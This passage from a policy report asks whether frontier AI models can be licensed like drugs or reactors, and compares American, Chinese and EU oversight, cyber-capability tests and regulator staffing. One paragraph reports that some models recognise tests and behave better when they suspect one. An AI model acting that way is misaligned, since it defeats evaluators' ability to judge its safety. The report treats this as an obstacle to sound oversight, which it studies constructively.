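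Until 2016 the company could go ahead if the EPA did nothing within the 90 days, much as drug companies could under the 1938 law. The EPA could demand tests, but it usually had to show first that many people would be exposed to the chemical or that it might pose an unreasonable risk, which is hard to show without tests. The law also let roughly 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market without this review.

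In 2016 Congress made it easier for the EPA to order tests and required it to make an explicit decision on every new chemical. EPA officials later told Congress that they had never received the staff or money to do this properly. Auditors reported in 2023 that the agency had typically met the 90-day deadline for fewer than one in ten reviews since 2017. Companies that used to get permission by default now often wait months, and the EPA still decides many cases on little data.

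Congress never required drug-style trials for new chemicals, perhaps because the trials would cost too much. Sales of a successful drug can cover years of testing, but many new chemicals sell in small quantities to a few industrial buyers.

### What the five regimes have in common

| | Regulated unit | Who tests | Who controls use | Who pays for harm | How many firms | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
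| Drugs | A molecule and its label | The company, under FDA rules | Doctors, pharmacists and insurers | Manufacturers, if patients sue and win | Many, but few for each disease | Companies neglect studies after approval |
| Nuclear power | A plant and its operating company | The applicant, with NRC review | Licensed operators | Plant owners, through a shared liability pool | 22 INPO members | Nobody connects warnings from different plants |
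| Aviation | A design, a factory, a plane and an airline | The manufacturer, partly on the FAA's behalf | Licensed pilots and mechanics | Manufacturers, airlines and their insurers | Two dominate large airliners | The manufacturer's staff withhold problems |
| Banking | A firm | Banks and supervisors | Bank managers, under supervision | Shareholders, the deposit insurance fund and sometimes taxpayers | More than 4,000 banks | Tests leave out the shock that comes, or supervisors act too late |
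| Chemicals | A substance | Often nobody | Mainly industrial buyers | Companies if victims can prove the cause, otherwise the victims | Many manufacturers and importers | The EPA decides late and on little data |

Chemicals come closest to showing what happens when a condition is missing. A new chemical is about as easy to define as a drug, a named company files the notice, and the EPA can refuse permission. But the EPA often has no test results to judge, and its veto has achieved much less than the FDA's. This is only one case, and chemicals differ from drugs in other ways, such as how long their harms take to appear, but it supports the view that a regulator needs evidence as well as the power to refuse permission.

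In all four of the other regimes, a named organisation applies for permission and remains answerable afterwards. Government experts can demand evidence, companies employ staff to deal with those experts, and some form of monitoring continues after the licence is granted. Regulation can still fail with all of this in place, as it did with Boeing and Silicon Valley Bank.

Having few firms in an industry seems to matter less than Carpenter and Ezell suspected. Supervisors oversee thousands of banks, although they concentrate on the largest. Firms do not need to make identical products either, since American utilities built reactors to many designs and the NRC licensed them plant by plant. Entirely new kinds of product are harder to license. The NRC wrote its rules around water-cooled reactors. A law of early 2019 required the NRC to create a route suited to other types, and the agency published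 the final rule in March 2026.

Separating promotion from regulation is neither clearly necessary nor enough. The FAA had a legal duty to promote aviation until 1996, and flying became far safer in the decades before that. The NRC kept a promotional attitude even after the two roles were separated.

Drugs, reactors and airliners all have licensed professionals in charge of their use, unlike most of banking and chemicals, possibly because a bad decision in a clinic, control room or cockpit can kill people quickly and a trained person is there to prevent it. Only nuclear power has a body like INPO, which inspects its own members and can put real pressure on them. Those members are unusually afraid of one another's accidents.

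These five regimes are a biased sample because all of them still exist. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had decided which airlines could fly which routes, after critics showed that it kept fares high and competitors out. A list of surviving regimes leaves out such cases, as well as products that nobody developed because a licence would have cost too much.

A licensing regime can look very successful if we count only accidents, even while companies are giving up on the product. In nuclear power, the first reactor at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania got its operating licence six years after its construction permit, while the second took 13 years. Longstreth and colleagues report that utilities had stopped ordering new reactors even before Three Mile Island, and stricter licensing was only one of several reasons for the long decline in construction that followed.

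## How are AI models already reviewed before release?

American, Chinese and European authorities all ask for evidence about some AI models, though no government has an equivalent of the FDA for AI. The United States asks developers for an early look at their most capable models, and in June 2026 a government order led one company to switch off two of them. In China, a company must test a chatbot and have officials accept the results before opening it to the public. The European Union requires developers to assess and report the risks of their models, but they do not have to wait for permission.

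### The American order of June 2026

The second Trump administration at first opposed most oversight of AI developers. It began to change its position partly because of Mythos, a model that Anthropic developed but considered too dangerous for public release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). An early draft of an executive order asked for 90 days of access to new models before release. The version Trump signed on 2 June asks for about a month (*Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, Defense One, 2026).

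Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The public release may be later still.

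The scheme is mainly about hacking. It covers models chosen by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in codes and electronic spying, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A model that was very good at helping people design pathogens but poor at hacking would presumably fall outside the scheme. The Commerce Department, whose centre CAISI evaluates AI models, has only a consulting role.

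The order's clause against authorising mandatory licensing only stops officials from treating the order itself as a source of licensing power. They can still use powers that Congress gave them in other laws, which another clause of the order leaves intact.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently, since they do not depend on AI companies for money. That would take extra time, which is scarce if the whole review lasts 30 days. Liu also wants the government to publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners, because companies that want early access currently cannot find out how to qualify.

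### The withdrawal of Claude Fable

Anthropic released a powerful model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. Three days later the government told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found it too complicated to block only foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

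The government has not published its order to Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it, and Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the department used national security export controls. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. Under that law, Commerce can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

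Anthropic gave its account of the cause in a statement published by MLex (2026), saying the government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models shared them. Outsiders cannot tell who was right without the government's letter or a technical report.

On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed this. Fable came back gradually, with new safeguards that pass more requests to weaker models. The government cleared Mythos 5 for American organisations, and Anthropic said it would coordinate with officials before giving it to more partners.

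The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that OpenAI also delayed the release of a model, GPT-5.6, because the White House asked it to. Cato does not mention a legal order. OpenAI could have agreed to wait without one, though it had an obvious reason to cooperate after the Fable episode.

All this happened before the agencies had finished the testing framework that the June order gave them 60 days to produce. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration planned to discuss it with companies the next day.

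### A "morally binding" accord

Pressure for stronger oversight grew after AI companies disclosed that their models had been involved in hacking incidents. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) signed an accord at the White House. Its formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

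The companies that signed the accord to "self-police" AI development promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the staff responsible for this monitoring enough authority to act. They also promised to hire an independent external auditor and have a board committee read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will later become law.

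On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). In principle, the FTC can act against a company that deceives customers about its safety promises. That could give the accord some legal force, but the administration has not announced any plan for such action.

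The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

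Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A release also does not depend on their findings. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December and release a new model on 1 January without breaking any of the dated commitments.

### Does the United States already license AI models?

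The Cato Institute argues that the American scheme is "a licensing system in disguise". Cato considers FDA-style approval a bad fit for AI, but it thinks the White House's version is worse in some ways. The FDA has an established process, decides on technical grounds and answers to Congress. Anthropic had none of these protections in June. The public did not know what had made Fable too dangerous or what would make it safe enough, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted.

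Cato also reports Anthropic's claim that officials had helped test the model and assured the company it was safe. The government then justified the controls with verbal evidence and produced no expert report. If officials can use export controls this way, or label a company a risk to the military's supply chain, they can punish any AI company they dislike. Cato wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and limits what officials can do.

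The White House order largely supports Cato's claim that the reviews lack standards and a way to appeal. The threshold for a covered model is classified, and the order creates no right that a court could enforce. If Commerce used the 2018 export law, most of its decisions under that law are also exempt from the usual court review of government agencies, although a company could still bring a constitutional claim. Commerce has kept its letter secret, so any reasons it gave are not public.

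Cato has less evidence for its claim that companies which refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. It does not name a company that refused and suffered for it. Anthropic says it had cooperated, so the Fable case is evidence that cooperation does not protect a company, which is a different complaint. The case also reveals little about how the testing framework operates, because officials had not finished the framework in June.

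The administration says the scheme is voluntary. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), contrasts the order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" and repeats that the order authorises no licensing. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the accord the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump promised the same day that the government would not limit AI's development.

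This accurately describes the June order, since a developer breaks no law by keeping a model from the NSA. It does not fit the Fable episode, because for 18 days Anthropic could not lawfully provide the model to foreign customers without the government's agreement, which amounts to licensing.

It still differed greatly from drug approval, in which the regulator decides whether to block a drug based on its trial results. An American AI developer can release a model without taking the government's tests, and the government can restrict a model that did well on them. The threat of a veto may make companies more cautious, but it gives them little guidance about what to test.

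### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that in practice covers most public chatbots. The measures exempt models that a company or laboratory develops and uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

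Officials call this a filing rather than a licence, but companies generally wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, to accept the filing before they launch. Baidu, for example, offered its chatbot Ernie by invitation from March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, after the regulator cleared a first group of services.

In China, the company does the first round of testing itself or hires someone to do it. It then gives the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) the results, its test questions, its list of forbidden keywords and access to the model. Local officials run their own tests and pass the case to the national office. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials asked the models large batches of questions, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping, and also reviewed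 the training data. One company failed its first attempt and wasn't sure why. Its staff asked other companies what to change, and it passed after several months.

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that lists 31 risks to test for and later became the basis of a national standard. Eight of the risks come under the heading "core socialist values" and include incitement to overthrow the state. Most of the others concern discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights, such as privacy. The list also covers answers that are too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical advice.

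The document sets numerical pass marks:

- The company needs at least 2,000 test questions, which must cover all 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in a separate set that it should not answer.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. These include questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.
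- Testers also check at least 4,000 items from the training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

Companies therefore know much more clearly than American developers what standard their models must meet, even if officials add questions of their own. The pass marks are not especially strict. A chatbot could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass that part of the test. That failure rate would be worrying if the questions were about something like making nerve gas.

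By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted filings for 302 services, and the total passed 600 by November 2025. Apps that only use a model with an accepted filing can complete an easier registration with a local office. Review before launch is evidently compatible with a large AI industry, at least if it mainly concerns the content of answers. The totals leave out services that failed or gave up, so they don't show how often officials reject a filing.

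### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. Since August 2025, companies that release a new general-purpose model have had to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They must also give information to companies that build products on the model. Some open-weight models are exempt from some of these requirements.

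Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so officials may hear about a model during training. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

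In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives developers one way to meet these duties. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model's risks, normally before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Officials can ask questions about a report, but the developer does not need their approval to launch.

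The Commission enforces these rules through the AI Office. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test a model or appoint outside experts to test it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are stronger and much more clearly defined than anything in the American accord, but officials will mostly use them after a model is on sale.

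### Why Europe postponed its high-risk rules

High-risk systems are AI products for sensitive uses, such as choosing between job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, and AI that serves a safety function in products such as medical devices. For most of the sensitive uses, the company does the conformity assessment itself, then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, the European label for products that meet the rules. AI in medical devices and some other products often also needs a check by a "notified body", an organisation designated by a national authority to do such assessments.

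The rules for sensitive uses were due to start on 2 August 2026 and those for products a year later. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

The Commission proposed the delay mainly because much of what companies needed to comply did not exist. The Act sets broad requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves the details to technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The Commission had asked Europe's standards organisations to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Many national governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules and designate notified bodies.

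Missing standards are a good explanation for the delay to the rules on sensitive uses. A company could have assessed itself without them, but it would have had to guess what the law required. A shortage of assessment bodies (called "notified bodies" in EU law) explains much less, because most of these companies do not need one. The shortage is more relevant to products. The EU had already extended deadlines under its medical device law in 2023, partly because there were too few notified bodies.

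Politics also contributed to the delay. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission included the delay in a wider package meant to make European business more competitive. The Commission originally proposed starting the rules once standards and other support were ready, or on the two later dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, mainly to give companies certainty. The rules will therefore start in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, unless the EU passes another delay.

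### What each system does without

In the United States, the NSA can study a model, the Commerce Department can restrict its export, and the White House can ask the company to delay its release, but no law specifies which test results should lead to which decision. Developers therefore don't know what standard to plan for, and Congress cannot easily check whether officials treat rival companies alike.

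China does connect testing to release, since a company needs acceptable results to launch. But outsiders can do little to check the regulator's work, because the CAC publishes the services it accepts and not its refusals or reasons. The tests also mostly cover what a chatbot tells its users. None of the 31 risks in the 2024 document concerns how well a model can break into computer networks, so a model that is very good at hacking could still pass easily. The filing rules do not apply to a powerful model that a developer keeps for its own use.

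In Europe, a company can release a general-purpose model without an official first deciding that it is safe enough. The European Commission can order a model's withdrawal, which may be an adequate substitute for prior approval if the company runs the model on its own servers and can switch it off. A withdrawal order would do little about a dangerous open-weight model, because people around the world would already have downloaded copies.

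## Is there a definable product and a test to base a licence on?

To license a model, officials must define exactly what the licence covers and have a test that predicts well how dangerous the model is. Drug regulators had both by 1962. For AI, careful legal drafting could solve much of the problem of definition, but finding a good test is an unsolved scientific problem.

### A product that keeps changing

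An AI developer can retrain a model and keep its name, whereas an aspirin tablet bought today contains the same molecule as one bought in 1950. Customers can also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) or connect it to tools such as a web browser. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such changes can alter a model's risks, and that regulators then cannot easily tell whether an incident with one version is relevant to the others.

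The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The earlier version completed the attack in three of ten attempts and the later one in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. But the later version also broke into a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

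The software around a model can matter as much as the model. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, tested 18 models on breaking into a live network and scored them on network records instead of the models' own claims (*The Offensive Frontier*). Only Claude Mythos finished at first, but a cheap "harness", a program that manages a model's tools and steps, then closed the gap, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study by AISI, found that models also got further with more computing power during the attack, and found no point at which extra power stopped helping.

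Developers also make one model behave differently for different people. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes training the model to be more cautious with users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. A licence would therefore have to specify a model's tools, spending limits and safeguards, much as a drug's label specifies the dose.

Existing rules are loose about changes to a model. Under EU guidelines, anything the original developer does to a model after its main training run counts as part of the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the original training took 6 × 10²⁵ calculations, another company could use up to 2 × 10²⁵ to remove the safeguards without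 taking on those duties, and removing them usually takes a tiny fraction of that.

California's 2025 law SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires a developer to publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" model, but large developers write their own rules for what counts as substantial.

Aviation and medicine offer better precedents. A company that makes a major change to a certified aircraft needs approval for the change but does not have to certify the whole aircraft again. Since 2022 American law has also let medical device makers get a plan for future changes approved in advance, and the FDA uses such plans for devices that contain AI. A model licence could similarly allow routine updates but require another review by the regulator if the model gained new tools or did much better on a test of dangerous abilities. This would do little about people who download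 an open-weight model and alter it, since they would have no reason to seek approval.

### Which models should need a licence?

Most current laws use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, to decide which models they cover. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes their definitions as "materially identical". A developer can tell before training whether such a law will apply, and outsiders have some chance of checking.

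Compute is a poor guide to danger, though. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that the number of models above 10²⁶ will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be well behind the frontier. California's rule also appears to miss a company that downloads somebody else's frontier model and cheaply fine-tunes it for hacking, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used more than 10²⁶ of compute. The EU lets a developer above its threshold of 10²⁵ argue that its model is not among the most capable, and lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold that is.

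The three states reserve their stricter duties for developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This exempts a laboratory that has spent billions of dollars of investors' money on a dangerous model but sells nothing, and includes a large retailer that trains a mediocre chatbot with enough computing power to qualify. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would instead cover developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, according to PolicyRisk's summary. That would include more young companies but still exempt the laboratory that sells nothing. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future.

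Trump's June 2026 order uses capability to decide which models it covers. That criterion is closest to what governments worry about, but a developer has to build a model before anyone can tell whether the rule covers it. A model could also score below the threshold in the government's test, then exceed it once a customer added a better harness. And the rule would cover a hacking model that only vetted defenders can use, because defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers.

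Other laws cover AI systems according to their intended use. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was written for systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or a loan, as Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains. This kind of rule covers a simple program for scoring loan applications, even though the program could never help anyone attack a power station. It may not cover a general-purpose model that could, because such an attack is not one of the model's intended uses.

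Compute works better as a simple first filter than as the final rule. Officials could use it to choose which models to test, keep the power to add others, and then require a licence for models with dangerous abilities.

### Danger before release

A thief can steal a model before its release, because its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are in effect a single computer file. *Certified Safe* cites 2024 research by the think tank RAND, which found that developers' security was inadequate and that even large investments might not keep out the best-equipped governments.

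A developer can also do damage by using an unreleased model for its own work. SB 53 requires large developers to assess this risk and send state officials a summary, normally every three months. Its rules on theft are weaker, because developers must report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. If a spy copied a developer's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it under this rule.

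*Certified Safe* proposes approval before training, when there would be no model to test. The regulator would have to judge the developer's security and plans instead, which is closer to issuing a construction permit for a reactor than to approving a drug.

A government could also take the power to stop models that are already running. In July 2026, after an "unprecedented" hack involving an OpenAI model, members of the House proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Such a power could apply whether or not a model has been released.

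### Known harms and unknown ones

Blood tests can show when a drug damages the liver. FDA reviewers look in particular for patients with signs of both injured liver cells and a build-up of bilirubin, a waste product that the liver normally clears. If nothing else explains the combination, roughly one in ten such patients will die or need a transplant. A few mild cases in a trial can therefore show that a drug could cause deaths, even if the trial was too small for any to occur.

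AI evaluators rarely know how to estimate a rate of harm from a test result. If a model can break into a test network, the chance that somebody will use it to shut down a hospital still depends on how many criminals get access, whether the safeguards hold and how well the hospital defends itself. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described this kind of uncertainty, in which people can name an event but cannot assign it a probability.

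Carpenter and Ezell add that AI may cause harms that nobody has imagined. They also warn against banning a model just because someone can describe a horrific outcome. Regulators would also need to consider how people would respond to the danger, or they could end up refusing every capable model.

Bills in Congress tend to assume that someone can quantify AI's benefits and risks. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from the US House of Representatives, calls risk mitigation acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking into account the probability and size of each. Officials might be able to roughly estimate the risk from hacking. But experts' estimates of the risk that a model escapes human control differ so widely that the result would depend mainly on whom the regulator asked.

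### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a product is 50% likely to be safe, and that safe products pass a certain test 90% of the time while unsafe ones pass 45% of the time. A safe product is twice as likely to pass, so each independent pass doubles the odds that the product is safe.

The odds start at 1 to 1. After one pass they are 2 to 1, or 67%, which is enough for a firm that accepts 60% confidence. A regulator that wants 95% needs odds of 19 to 1. Four passes give only 16 to 1, and five give 32 to 1, or 97%. The regulator's standard therefore requires four more tests than the firm's.

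If unsafe products instead pass 85% of the time, each pass multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, so the firm needs eight passes and the regulator needs 52. Even a safe product has only about a 0.4% chance of passing 52 times in a row. A sensible regulator would allow some failures and count them against the product, but a typical safe product would then need roughly 270 tests to reach 95%, compared with about seven using the better test.

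The starting guess matters much less than the quality of the test. Even if only one product in ten were safe, the regulator would need just eight passes on the better test.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Running 52 similar tests helps little if they all miss the same problem. The calculation also assumes that the regulator knows how often unsafe products pass. Drug regulators can estimate this by checking how medicines that turned out to be harmful did in trials. AI evaluators have few confirmed disasters to study, so they cannot say with confidence whether dangerous models pass closer to 45% or 85% of the time.

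### What evaluators could measure in 2026

Tests of hacking ability are among the most advanced. AISI spent five months creating its hardest one, Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it built with a security firm. AISI planted a way in for earlier tests, but not for this one. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and it has to take control of the Windows systems in the research division.

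On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved the cyber test in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI's chief executive had expected the test to last much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

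*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the many conditions AISI stated for its test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, and one important Windows security feature was off. The network was also small, with no cloud services, and a router error gave the models better access at the start than AISI intended. But a better harness, a bigger budget or human help could have improved the models' results.

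A success like this proves that a model can do something under the stated conditions, but a failure proves less because a better harness might have changed the outcome. The test also did not establish how well the safeguards work, which largely determines what the public can do with the model. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra its own "Critical" rating for hacking ability and released it with safeguards in mid-November. AISI had tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, so a government body can gather useful evidence within days, before a launch.

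Pass-or-fail tests can make progress look more sudden than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run that finished. But on the graded tasks in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any at the top level.

Tests also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). AISI took slightly longer than that to create Zero Energy. David Slater, a co-founder of the testing company Armadin, told Axios that his company had concluded by late 2025 that public hacking benchmarks were "useless" (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). Slater sells a competing service,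 but AISI's experience suggests that he is at least partly right.

Evaluators have not settled on common methods either. The EU requires developers of models with systemic risk to use "standardised protocols", while SB 53 lets each large developer set its own danger thresholds. Government institutes from countries including Britain, Japan and Singapore have run joint tests since 2024, partly to compare methods. Common methods would make it easier to compare two models fairly, but would not improve how well a test predicts harm.

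Some models can also recognise a test. Since 2025 developers and outside researchers have reported finding comments in models' written reasoning that a situation looks artificial, and in some experiments the models behaved better when they suspected a test. If an unsafe model always behaved well in tests, it would pass at least as often as a safe one, so no number of passes would make the regulator more confident that a model was safe. Evaluators can make tests more realistic or study the model's internal workings, but they cannot yet rely on either approach to catch an unsafe model that behaves well in tests.

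### What safety cases and monitoring can add

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators require one for nuclear plants, for example. An AI developer's safety case could combine tests of a model's abilities with evidence about its safeguards, its security and who will have access. A model that is very good at hacking might still qualify for a licence if the developer could show that criminals were unlikely to get much help from it. *The Frontier Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would similarly have outside bodies assess whether the largest developers' safety frameworks reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

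But a long argument can hide a lack of evidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe.

Monitoring after release can reveal common harms that nobody predicted. It is less useful against hackers, who try to avoid attention. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* calls the current picture "remarkably murky" because it depends on a few sources, such as occasional reports from security companies.

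An incident report filed after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it. Near misses could give regulators some warning, as similar malfunctions at other plants might have done before Three Mile Island. However, most of California's categories of critical safety incident apply only after someone has been harmed.

Monitoring would be more useful if developers released models gradually. A developer could start with a few hundred vetted users, then add paying customers and finally the public, and the regulator could stop each expansion. Problems that the tests missed would then affect fewer people at first. A developer cannot expand access in stages after publishing a model's weights, so a regulator would need much stronger evidence before approving an open-weight release.

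## Can governments staff an expert and independent regulator?

Suppose a developer applies for a licence and argues in a long safety case that its new model would give criminals little help with hacking. Officials need to have set the tests in advance. They must repeat the important ones, because the developer may have tried only weak attacks on its own safeguards. They must also notice what the safety case leaves out. If the evidence is poor, they have to refuse the licence, even though the company may lose a lot of money with each week of delay, and then defend the refusal in court.

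No government office in the United States or Europe does all of this for AI models. The closest are CAISI, Britain's AISI and the European Commission's AI Office.

| | CAISI (US) | AISI (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | About 125 in 2025, many of them working on other matters |
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | Roughly $80–90 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
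| Pay for specialists | Ceiling just below $200,000 for most civil servants | About £65,000 to £145,000 in job adverts | Often about €50,000 to €70,000 to start |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Developers must report on risks, normally before release |
| Power over a release | None | None | Can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model |

AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by the spring of 2026, according to its parent ministry, DSIT (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The Associated Press puts it at eight times in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), probably because Transformer also counts a $10 million loan that CAISI is spending over two years. Fifty specialists who each cost $300,000 in pay, taxes and office space would use up CAISI's $15 million and leave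 nothing for computing.

AISI has tested about one model a month since it began in November 2023, so a licensing agency for frontier models might need only a few hundred people at first, far fewer than the FDA. This is a rough guess, because the agency would also need lawyers, inspectors and staff to check updates, and would have to examine each model more thoroughly than AISI does in a few days.

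Computing could become a larger expense for regulators, because low-budget tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI has warned of this. So far, though, experts' time seems scarcer than computing power. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the Zero Energy network cost very little compared with the months of work AISI put into building the network.

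The AI Office has by far the strongest legal powers of the three, but it also funds AI research and helps European companies adopt the technology. The American Atomic Energy Commission had a similar mix of duties. The AI Office buys some of its expertise from outside. In 2025 the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing risks such as hacking and biological weapons. A panel of up to 60 independent scientists can also formally alert the office to a dangerous model.

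### CAISI's year

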